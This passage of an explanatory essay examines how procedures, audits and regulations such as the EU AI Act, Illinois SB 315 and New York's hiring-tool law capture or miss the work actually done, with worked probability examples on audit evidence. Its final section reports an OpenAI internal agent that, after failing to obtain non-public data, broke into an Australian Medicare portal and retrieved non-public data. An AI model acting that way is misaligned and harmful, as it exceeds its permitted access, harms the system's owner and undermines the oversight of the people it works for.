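In 2018, seven years after the campaign began, the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) investigated wrong-side blocks and recommended that the Royal College of Anaesthetists set up a working group to evaluate current practices for preventing them. The group was to consider whether the patient is conscious, changes in the patient's position, and the number of wrong-site blocks relative to the number of blocks given. The figure of 67 cases did not include the number of blocks given, so it could not show a rate.

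The Safe Anaesthesia Liaison Group (SALG) formed the working party. According to SALG's *Stop Before You Block*, the working party's evidence included a survey of specialists, data from 20,000 blocks at one NHS trust, and three-month trials of the new process at several British sites. Some trials were self-reported and others were observational. Self-reported trials alone would have been open to the problem that the survey had exposed, because a person who checks early can sincerely report a check.

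The group published the revised procedure in 2021, with the steps "prep, stop, block". According to MDU's *Anaesthetists reminded to 'stop before you block'*, the assistant holds the tray until they have confirmed the side, and any delay means starting the process again. An anaesthetist who follows the procedure cannot easily check the side when the patient arrives and then insert the needle ten minutes later. The assistant would also notice a missed check. The procedure changes the sequence of the work, whereas a reminder would have relied on the anaesthetist's memory. But two people in a hurry can still agree to hand over the tray without looking at the mark.

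*Prep Stop Block* (2021), an article from the Association for Perioperative Practice (AfPP), says the new procedure's main aim is to standardise practice across hospitals so that investigators can analyse future events against a common framework. SALG states the same purpose in the procedure itself. The article explains that the procedure is not presented as a barrier to wrong-side blocks, and predicts that they will become less common but not disappear.

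Giving hospitals a common written rule is a sensible use of work-as-prescribed. If one hospital requires the check just before inserting the needle and another leaves the timing open, the same early check breaks the rule at the first hospital and complies with it at the second. A common rule lets investigators compare the two cases. It does not ensure that practice becomes uniform, or explain why staff at a particular hospital check early.

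### Whether two analysts would agree

Two analysts who read the same documents on nerve blocks could easily fill in the grid differently. One might treat the check as a single practice that anaesthetists perform unreliably, and the other might divide it into three practices. They could also disagree about the survey, since an anonymous answer is a disclosure to researchers but not to the hospital.

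Published studies define even the basic terms differently. *Rethinking learning from incidents in healthcare* includes policies and guidelines in work-as-imagined, whereas Shorrock treats prescribed work as a separate category. The paper also adds *work-as-experienced*, the communication and care that a patient receives, on the grounds that patients often see the whole course of their care when no member of staff does.

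*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* likewise treats written procedures as work-as-imagined. It compares a veterinary hospital's procedures for giving medicines by infusion, which set out seven tasks, with a model of the actual work, which contains 43 functions. In Shorrock's terms, it compares work-as-prescribed with work-as-done. If staff never performed one of the seven tasks, an analyst following the veterinary study would call it Ignorance and Fantasy, and an analyst following Shorrock would call it Defunct. The label affects the remedy, because a manager can correct a mistaken idea in a conversation but has to withdraw or rewrite a rule that nobody follows. The two totals depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the work, so they do not on their own show how far practice had departed from the procedures.

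Work-as-done causes similar trouble. *Protocols versus practice* found that community pharmacists in England departed from written procedures when they checked prescriptions. The researchers call this checking work-as-done, but they observed it in a simulation and acknowledge that the artificial setting limited the usual interruptions. Under Shorrock's wider scheme, it would be work-as-simulated. The pharmacists made real judgements about the prescriptions they were given, so the study's label is defensible, but another analyst could reasonably reject it.

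*Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system* applied the four varieties to three sources of data on how patients take part in producing national clinical pathways. The researchers found no linear or sequential relationship between the varieties, which fits a picture of overlapping sets better than a chain from idea to rule to practice. The study also shows that one team could sort its material into the four varieties, but not whether a second team would have sorted it the same way.

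Neither Shorrock's 2021 slides nor the 2024 set reports a test of agreement between analysts. In a simple test, two analysts could read the same 100 descriptions of practices and separately answer the four yes-or-no questions about each. If they agreed on each question 90% of the time, and disagreements on one question were unrelated to disagreements on the others, they would put a practice in the same row only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

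Some of that agreement would be due to chance. Suppose each analyst judges 80 of the 100 practices to be disclosed. By chance they would agree on 68 of the 100 on average, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure of agreement, is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement. For an observed agreement of 90%, it would be (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. Analysts could probably raise this figure by first agreeing on the exact practice, the period, the person who imagines it and the audience that hears about it.

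### Patterns in stories

Even if everyone agreed on the grid, some situations would fit more than one archetype, because the archetypes do not exclude one another. In McIlhenny's laser case, one supervisor's visit involves two practices and five of the seven archetypes. Following the policy to the letter is imagined, prescribed and disclosed but not done, so three archetypes apply. The local workaround is done but not prescribed, and the supervisor does not hear about it, so The Messy Reality and Taboo apply.

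This would be a serious fault in a scheme for counting incidents. If a hospital assigned each incident to one archetype and then reported that Taboo had fallen by a fifth, the fall might only reflect a change in how someone sorted the incidents. The hospital could instead count the four yes-or-no answers separately and use the archetypes as labels for discussion.

Shorrock appears to intend the seven archetypes for discussion, and overlap between them does little harm to that purpose. In slides from 2024, Shorrock calls the archetypes and proxies a tool for thinking and for conversation. Just before presenting the archetypes, Shorrock lists the writer Christopher Booker's seven story archetypes, which include the quest, comedy and tragedy. A novel can be both a quest and a comedy, and readers who disagree about which it is may learn something from the argument.

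*Postcards from work* (Shorrock, 2023) uses short stories that clinicians write on postcards about their own observations and experiences. The writer can describe a dilemma or a conflict between goals without first deciding which variety of work it concerns.

The 2024 slides also include two questions for the audience: what outsiders might find surprising about your work, and what you might be reluctant to tell them. The first is likely to bring out work that others imagine wrongly, and the second is likely to bring out taboo work. In the office, the second question would probably uncover the 700 skimmed files sooner than a request to fill in a grid, provided the person asking cannot discipline anyone for the answer.

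## Why audits mostly see disclosed work

Caseworkers may well tell someone who cannot discipline them about the 700 skimmed files. An auditor is rarely in that position, because anything a caseworker admits can become a written finding that her manager has to answer. Caseworkers therefore have a reason to tell the auditor what they tell the manager. Most of the documents an auditor collects also come from the office.

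The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives general guidance on auditing in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the fourth edition of its standard ISO 19011. A management system is the set of policies, processes and responsibilities that an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. In an audit, an independent auditor gathers evidence about this system and evaluates how far the system meets a set of requirements, called the *audit criteria*. ISO defines *audit evidence* as "records, statements of fact or other information" that are relevant to the criteria and verifiable. Records and statements are mostly work-as-disclosed, but "other information" can include what an auditor sees, measures or tests.

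### An audit of the office, step by step

Suppose a regulator's auditor spends three days at the invented caseworker office. The four main varieties of work are enough to describe some steps in this example, but others need terms from Shorrock's wider list of proxies.

| Step | What happens in the office | Variety of work |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The auditor adopts the written procedure, with its eight minutes of checks, as the standard | Prescribed |
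| Scope | The auditor and the manager agree to cover the review of recommendations from January to March | Imagined |
| Sample | The auditor picks 60 cases from the software's list of completed reviews | Measured |
| Documents | The auditor reads the 60 review forms, the Friday reports and the training certificates | Disclosed |
| Interviews | The team leader and two caseworkers explain how they review a case | Disclosed |
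| Site visit | A caseworker reviews a few files while the auditor watches | Observed, or simulated if she uses a practice file |
| Findings | The auditor compares the evidence with the procedure and reports conformity or nonconformity | Judged |
| Corrective actions | The office rewrites an instruction and sends the auditor proof that it has done so | Prescribed, then disclosed |

Only the site visit brings the auditor into the same room as the work, and many audits leave it out or keep it short.

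The criteria limit what the auditor can find. The procedure does not mention telephoning an applicant about a missing payslip, so when a caseworker does this, the auditor has no requirement to compare it with. ISO allows auditors to note good practices as well as failures, but they have to come across those practices first. The scope also limits what the auditor can find, since an audit that covers only the reviews excludes the decision to employ only five caseworkers.

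Sampling also limits what auditors see. According to the 2018 edition of the standard, auditors work from samples because they have limited time and resources. In the office, the sample comes from a list of completed reviews. If a software fault sent some letters out without review, those cases would not be on the list, and a sample of any size drawn from it would miss them.

Requiring verifiable evidence is sensible, since nobody should lose a certificate over a rumour, but it favours some facts over others. A second person can check that a caseworker completed a form at 11:20 on a Tuesday, but not whether she was thinking about the payslips at the time. ISO also expects auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Two auditors who read the same 60 forms will count the same number of blank fields, but two who watch different caseworkers on different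 mornings may form different impressions. Auditors who want reproducible conclusions therefore have a good professional reason to prefer the forms.

The main changes in the 2026 edition expand the guidance on remote auditing, in which the auditor works away from the organisation's premises. Remote access can make it easier to examine many records, and ISO notes that auditors can combine it with visits. But an auditor on a video call is less likely to notice a ringing telephone or a queue of unopened files.

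### A good design and a working control

Financial auditors call a measure that prevents or detects errors a *control*. They distinguish between a control that would work if people carried it out and one that people do carry out. *AS 2201* sets out this distinction. It is a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

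A control has *design effectiveness* if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed. Eight minutes of careful comparison would probably catch most wrong recommendations, so the office's procedure could pass this test, read literally, even though five caseworkers have no way of following it. A control has *operating effectiveness* if it works in practice as its designers intended and the person performing it has the necessary authority and competence. The office should fail this test. An auditor who tests only the design has examined work-as-prescribed, while one who tests the operation is trying to reach work-as-done.

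How close an audit gets to the work as done depends on its method. The PCAOB ranks four audit methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, observing them, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective.

Ranking documents above observation makes sense when a document preserves the reviewer's reasoning, for example a note that two payslips contradict a bank statement. Documents can cover a whole year, while an observer sees only a few reviews, and the people being observed may take unusual care. The ranking makes much less sense when the document is just a tick. According to PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), verifying that a manager signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review is effective.

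The alert includes an example of a better test. A company has four branches, and each month the financial controller of each branch compares its expenses with the previous year and the forecast, investigates large differences and discusses them with the chief financial officer. The auditor selects some of these reviews, repeats the comparison with the controller's figures, checks whether the controller picked out the same differences, and finds out what the controller did about them. The auditor also attends some of the meetings or reads summaries of them. In the caseworker office, the equivalent would be for the auditor to read a file and reach a decision before looking at what the caseworker decided and why.

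Auditors have not always gone this far, even where regulators inspect their work. PCAOB's *Observations From 2010 Inspections of Domestic Annually Inspected Firms* (2012) covers 309 audits. In 46 of them (15%), the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal control. The 2013 alert describes some of the shortcuts. One team tested highly subjective controls three to six months before year-end, then updated its results by asking general questions about whether anything had changed. Another relied on tests by the company's own internal auditors without repeating any. Both teams accepted somebody's account of the control instead of testing it. The 15% figure is old, and inspectors did not find this failure in the other 263 audits.

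### Sixty complete records

A calculation on the office shows why a sign-off is such weak evidence. *Nominal review* is review that the records show as having taken place, although the reviewer examined the case little or not at all. The auditor wants to know whether review in the office is real or nominal, and at the start considers the two equally likely. Suppose that:

- all five caseworkers review in the same way, either really or nominally;
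- if review is real, each record is complete with probability 0.995;
- if review is nominal, each record is complete with probability 0.99;
- whether one record is complete has no bearing on the others.

The two probabilities are invented, but they are close together because the software does not release a letter until somebody has filled in the form. A caseworker who never opened the file therefore leaves nearly as good a record as one who read it twice.

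By Bayes' rule, the auditor multiplies the odds by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. One complete record multiplies the odds of real review by 0.995 / 0.99, or about 1.005. If all 60 records in the sample are complete, the auditor multiplies by this ratio 60 times:

(0.995 / 0.99)^60 ≈ 1.35

An office with real review would produce a perfect sample 74% of the time, and an office with nominal review 55% of the time. A perfect sample therefore moves the odds of real review only from even to about 1.35 to 1, or from a probability of 50% to about 57%. The auditors would still report that all sampled cases had a complete record of human review, which sounds like stronger evidence than it is.

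Checking more records strengthens the evidence slowly. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of real review, the auditor would need about 595 complete records in a row, and an office with real review would produce such a run only about one time in twenty. Complete records could also favour nominal review, because a caseworker absorbed in a difficult file might forget a field that a colleague clicking through the form by habit would fill in. If nominal review gave complete records with probability 0.999, the same 60 records would favour nominal review by about 1.27 to 1.

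An incomplete record is more informative because, under the original assumptions, it is twice as likely if review is nominal. One blank form among the 60 would shift the odds to about 1.5 to 1 in favour of nominal review. But the usual corrective action would be to make the blank field compulsory. Every record would then be complete at the next audit, and the auditor would lose even this weak evidence.

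### Ten planted errors

Suppose instead that the auditor secretly plants ten wrong recommendations among the day's 1,000 cases. Caseworkers would catch each one with probability 0.8 if their review were real and 0.1 if it were nominal. They catch two of the ten.

Each error that they catch favours real review by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 to 1. Each error that they miss favours nominal review by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1. With eight misses and two catches, the odds in favour of nominal review are:

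4.5^8 / 8^2 ≈ 2,600 to 1

Adding the 60 complete records to this result would reduce the odds only to about 1,900 to 1. The test would have been just as informative if the caseworkers had done well. If they had caught eight of the ten, the odds would have been more than 800,000 to 1 in favour of real review.

Such numbers are only as good as their assumptions, and the most important one is that a careful reviewer would catch 80% of the errors. If the auditor had planted subtle errors that real review catches only half the time, two catches out of ten would favour nominal review by about 4.4 to 1. The auditor can check the 80% assumption by giving the same ten files to experienced caseworkers with all the time they need. Without this comparison, the office could fairly reply that the test was too hard.

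The calculation also leaves out a third possibility. Given the office's arithmetic, it is quite likely that the caseworkers read 300 files properly and glance at the other 700. If the planted files were as likely as any others to be among the 300, the caseworkers would catch each error with probability 0.31 (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1). Two catches out of ten are about as probable in that case as under purely nominal review. So the result rules out careful review of every file, but it doesn't show whether the caseworkers are dividing their effort sensibly or neglecting the files in general. The auditor could distinguish the two by planting errors in both refusals and approvals and counting the catches in each group.

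A planted error also has to look like an ordinary one and must never harm a real applicant. In the example, the caseworkers missed eight wrong recommendations, so somebody must stop eight letters from going out. And once caseworkers know about the test, they may read more carefully to find the planted files. The extra care would be welcome, but the result would then be a poor guide to how they reviewed files in the months before the test.

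### What studies of auditing have found

The office is invented, so its numbers are not evidence of how real audits perform. Researchers have criticised auditing for decades, though much of their work is argument and qualitative study. In the best-known general account, *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that work has to leave documents behind before anyone can audit it. Organisations therefore build systems that produce such documents, and auditors come to check these systems more than the work they are supposed to control.

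*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes *safety work*, which is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments or holding safety meetings, from the *safety of work*, which is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence of the safety of work because the safety of work is extremely difficult to measure or demonstrate. In the caseworker office, the completed form would take the place of evidence that somebody had caught a mistaken refusal.

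Rae and Provan argue that organisations still need safety work, because one that did none could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough for safety, and so could not carry on its business. On this view, an audit can reassure people while adding little to what anyone knows about the work. The paper presents a model of how the substitution could happen, but does not measure how often it does.

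*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) supports part of the model. It found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work: setting rules, proving safety to outsiders and affirming that safety matters. They had difficulty doing physical safety work, such as changing the workplace, within their organisations, and they often could not say what objective a task served. They can give an auditor plenty of documents, which may be accurate accounts of meetings and inspections.

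Ben Hutchinson found that health and safety audits were not effective at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, according to Bateman's summary of his research on a forum run by the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*. The audits were more a source of comfort than a tool for identifying serious problems. In *Safety Audits Differently*, Hummerdal lists similar concerns he has heard from practitioners, including that audits encourage "acceptable images of work" and that injuries still occur on projects with good audit results. The injuries prove little by themselves, because a good audit at best lowers the chance of an accident. A stronger test would compare what auditors reported with an independent measurement of the same thing.

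### The Gujarat experiment

Such a comparison exists for industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air emissions, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The plant chooses the auditor and pays for the audit.

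On paper the system had strong safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strip auditors of their certificates for inaccurate reports. Someone auditing the system by its rules alone might have judged it well designed. But plants reported paying a mean of about 24,000 rupees (some 480 US dollars) for an audit, while the true cost for textile plants, which made up most of the sample, was roughly 40,000. Some auditors could hardly have taken all the readings they reported. The board believed the reports were unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

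Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They assigned about half at random to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
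2. Auditors received a fixed fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year, from a central pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers called these visits *backchecks*.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

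The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers arranged backchecks at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the backchecks. If plants had been managing their emissions to stay just within the law, the backchecks would have clustered there too. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up data to show plants as narrowly compliant. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

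The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change cannot be explained simply by more honest firms moving to the new system. Plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

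An audit report is itself a disclosure, made by an auditor who also has customers and costs. The experiment shows that money and the risk of a check can strongly affect such disclosures. It cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together, but some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy pay helped. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors or countries. The board often punished serious violations, so plants had a reason to care whether reports were truthful.

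Independence protects against false reports, but it does not strengthen weak evidence, which is the problem in the caseworker office. An honest auditor, assigned at random and paid from a central pool, would still find 60 complete records and report them correctly. However, a completed form is weak evidence that a caseworker read the file carefully. In Gujarat, the auditors could take chimney readings, which closely measure the pollution the regulator cares about, but many did not take them or did not report what they showed.

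### What better audits reach, and what they cost

Defenders of auditing can fairly reply that all this describes bad audits. Besides counting forms, competent auditors watch people work, repeat their checks and arrive without notice. The standards support this reply. ISO lists observation, measurement and test among the ways to obtain objective evidence. PCAOB recommends *walkthroughs*, in which the auditor follows one transaction from start to finish, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning them at each important point. It also tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies cannot predict them. However, these practices differ a good deal in how close they come to work-as-done.

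The easiest improvement requires only documents. An auditor can work out within minutes from the office's case numbers and staff list that the caseworkers cannot be spending eight minutes on every file, and then use the interviews to ask how they divide their time.

An auditor can get part of the answer by observing. At her usual pace, a caseworker reviews about 100 files in three and a half hours, half her working day. If she gives every file the full eight minutes because the auditor is sitting beside her, she will finish 26 and fall 74 behind, so an auditor who counts the files can notice that the morning was unusual. This takes half a day of the auditor's time for one caseworker out of five. The auditor would see which documents she opens and when she phones someone, but would still have to ask her why.

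Arriving unannounced removes the chance to prepare. In Gujarat, plants under both systems knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution control equipment on those days and switch it off afterwards. Only the backchecks were unannounced. But caseworkers can still change their behaviour once they see an auditor, just as hospital staff cleaned their hands more often when an auditor was in view. An auditor on a surprise visit therefore learns more from yesterday's files than from watching today's work, because nobody can go back and read those files more carefully. The main drawbacks are disruption and, possibly, a loss of trust. A caseworker who expects surprise inspections may be less willing to admit to a shortcut in conversation.

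Repeating the review produces the strongest evidence in PCAOB's ranking, but it does little to distinguish real review from nominal review when the AI system is usually right. Suppose that the system is wrong in 2% of cases and that caseworkers never overturn a correct recommendation. With the same catch rates as before, 99.6% of decisions would be correct under real review and 98.2% under nominal review. An auditor who rereads 60 files and finds every decision correct has raised the odds in favour of real review to only about 2.3 to 1. That is better than 1.35 to 1, but rereading the files at eight minutes each takes eight hours, more than a third of a three-day audit. On average, 60 files would include only about one wrong recommendation. To encounter ten, the number in the planted test, the auditor would have to reread about 500 files, which would take 67 hours.

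The same calculation explains why repeated measurement worked so well in Gujarat. In backchecks of plants under the old system, over 40% of readings exceeded the legal limit, so even a modest number of checks found many violations that an honest auditor should have reported. Where errors are rare, auditors must either take a very large sample or plant errors themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person in charge secretly makes random changes and checks whether the monitor reports them. They considered backchecks a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution already varies at random.

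Planted errors come closest to showing whether caseworkers give a file real attention, because a caseworker can hardly correct a well-made one without noticing that something is wrong. They do not show how she noticed, or what she does with files unlike the planted ones. They also require far more access than an auditor usually has. Somebody must write believable files, put them into the live system and intercept the letters, and an outside auditor can rarely do this without help from the managers whose office is being tested. Managers who help may warn the team leader.

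An auditor with three days could combine several of these practices by spending an hour on staffing and volume, a morning beside one caseworker, a day rereading the previous day's refusals, and the rest on interviews and documents. That auditor would probably discover that caseworkers skim many files, but would need more time to get a precise figure. Funding such an audit is harder. In Gujarat, the new fee was nearly twice what plants reported paying under the old system, before the cost of the backchecks, and the money came from a pool raised for the study. A plant that chose and paid its own auditor had little reason to spend more on a report that was more likely to show a violation.

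## What rules and reports on AI oversight record

A law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors. Other rules on AI oversight rely even more on what organisations write about themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight but relies on the companies and public bodies that sell or use the systems to provide most of the evidence.

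### The EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. According to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for practitioners, providers must build in the means of oversight, such as a stop button and clear outputs. Deployers must appoint people with the competence, training and authority to use them. These duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that help public authorities decide who receives essential benefits. If the invented office were in the EU, its system would probably be high-risk, with the supplier as provider and the office as deployer.

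Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Nearly all of these requirements concern what people *can* do. A supplier could comply by giving the caseworkers a clear screen, an accurate manual and a button for overruling the recommendation, even if no caseworker ever used it.

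The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 14, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 requires the system's log to identify the people who verified it. An inspector would find two names in the log, but could not tell from them whether the second person had looked at the image or simply agreed with the first.

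Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it, as well as "the necessary support". It sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Support arguably includes enough time to read the file, and an office with 126 seconds per case would struggle to rebut that argument. But the office could prove that it met the other three conditions with job descriptions and training certificates.

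Logs come closer than anything else in the Act to recording the work itself. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most systems, however, Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but doesn't list the events to record. A supplier might record each recommendation and final decision but not how long the caseworker had the file open. An office that wanted that information would have to ask for it before buying the system.

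Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must also complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers do this assessment themselves for most uses listed in Annex III, which include public benefits and recruitment. They examine their own quality management and technical documentation, including their assessment of what human oversight the system needs. Outside bodies help assess some biometric systems and certain products that already need outside certification. Because the assessment happens before the system is used, it cannot cover what the caseworkers later do. The provider must monitor the system after the sale, but it will learn about the caseworkers mainly from what the office sends it.

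None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but shortly beforehand the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Until then, an organisation that claims to comply with Article 14 is describing a voluntary effort, and no authority can enforce the claim.

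### Illinois, the White House accord and ISO/IEC 42001

The Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Its main requirements cover companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these companies must publish and implement a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which also covers internal governance and the company's own use of its models. They must also issue transparency reports before deploying new models and report serious safety incidents.

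Annual independent audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require them. The auditor examines compliance, much of it with the company's own framework. If the framework states that a named executive approves every internal use of a new model, the auditor can ask for the approvals and question the executive. If the company promises "appropriate human oversight", the auditor has much less to test, which gives companies some reason to write vaguely.

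As in Gujarat's old system, the audited company hires the auditor. Illinois's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law's confidential reporting channels and its protection for employees who raise safety concerns. These could produce franker accounts by helping people who know about a problem but are afraid to mention it.

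CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that President Trump encouraged AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" in the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. OpenAI says it has committed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Since the accord creates no legal duty, the company and its chosen assessor have to agree on what the assessor may see and publish.

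Organisations can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. They assess the risks and effects of their AI systems, record which of the standard's controls apply to them and why, and carry out internal audits and management reviews. The standard's guidance mentions human reviewers who can override a system's output, but each organisation decides where it needs them. An outside body can certify the management system, so the invented office could obtain a certificate by showing how it assigns, trains and supervises reviewers.

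| Instrument | What it prescribes about oversight | Evidence | Who produces the evidence | Variety of work it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 43 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment | Usually the provider | Prescribed, and imagined where designers assume how people will use the system |
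| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | In practice, appointments, instructions and training records | The deployer | Prescribed and disclosed |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic recording of events | Logs | The system, in the form the provider chose | Measured |
| Illinois SB 315 | Internal governance and control of internal use, as the developer's framework sets them out | Framework, transparency and incident reports, yearly audit | The developer and the auditor it hires | Prescribed, disclosed and judged |
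| White House accord | Safety controls, with outside assessment | Whatever the company and assessor agree to publish | The company and its assessor | Disclosed and judged |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls that the organisation selects for its own AI systems | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits, certification audit | The organisation and the certification body | Prescribed, disclosed and judged |

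The table lists minimum requirements. A certifier, or an auditor under the Illinois law, could get closer to work-as-done than the table suggests by watching people work or repeating their decisions. But a company can prepare most of the listed evidence without anyone watching a reviewer handle a case.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in 2023, so it already has a record of enforcement. The law concerns bias audits, not human review, and compliance does not show whether recruiters examine a tool's recommendations. But like the rules on human oversight, it relies on organisations to produce evidence about themselves.

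New York City's Local Law 144 covers *automated employment decision tools*, software that scores or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers who use one must have an independent party audit it for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The audit reports an *impact ratio* for each group, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The ratio doesn't measure what recruiters did with the recommendations.

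The city's rules specify what an audit must report but leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the auditor decides how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also exclude some historical data, such as data from a particular period, if they disclose the choice. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

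For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18 employers (under 5%) had posted an audit report, and only 13 had posted the required notice.

The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do, so these figures do not show that 95% of the employers broke it. An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such tool, because it believes its recruiters make the real decisions, or because it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. An employer's belief that its recruiters make the real decisions can thus exempt a tool from the law, and the law does not require the employer to publish evidence for that belief.

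The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors reviewed 32 companies that the department had examined. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

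The auditors had not proved the "potential" violations, and one company could account for several of them, so the result does not show that more than half of the companies broke the law. But two public bodies looked at the same companies and reached very different totals, which casts serious doubt on the department's reviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints.

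An employer that posts no audit may attract less attention than one that posts a poor audit, even if its conduct is worse, because the department and the public have nothing to question. According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces, the department had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they were unlikely to complain about it.

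The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better reviews should catch more faults in what employers publish, but inspectors would need other evidence, such as an employer's software contracts, to find undisclosed tools.

### A breach that OpenAI did not know about

The employers in New York could find out which hiring tools they used, but a company may not know what its own AI systems have done, and then it can't report it even if it wants to. OpenAI was in this position in the summer of 2026, after one of its AI agents broke into an Australian government website. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by searching websites and running programs.

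Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent was researching medical spending for OpenAI. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

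OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it the next afternoon.

The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but did not tell the agency. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to share even partial information.

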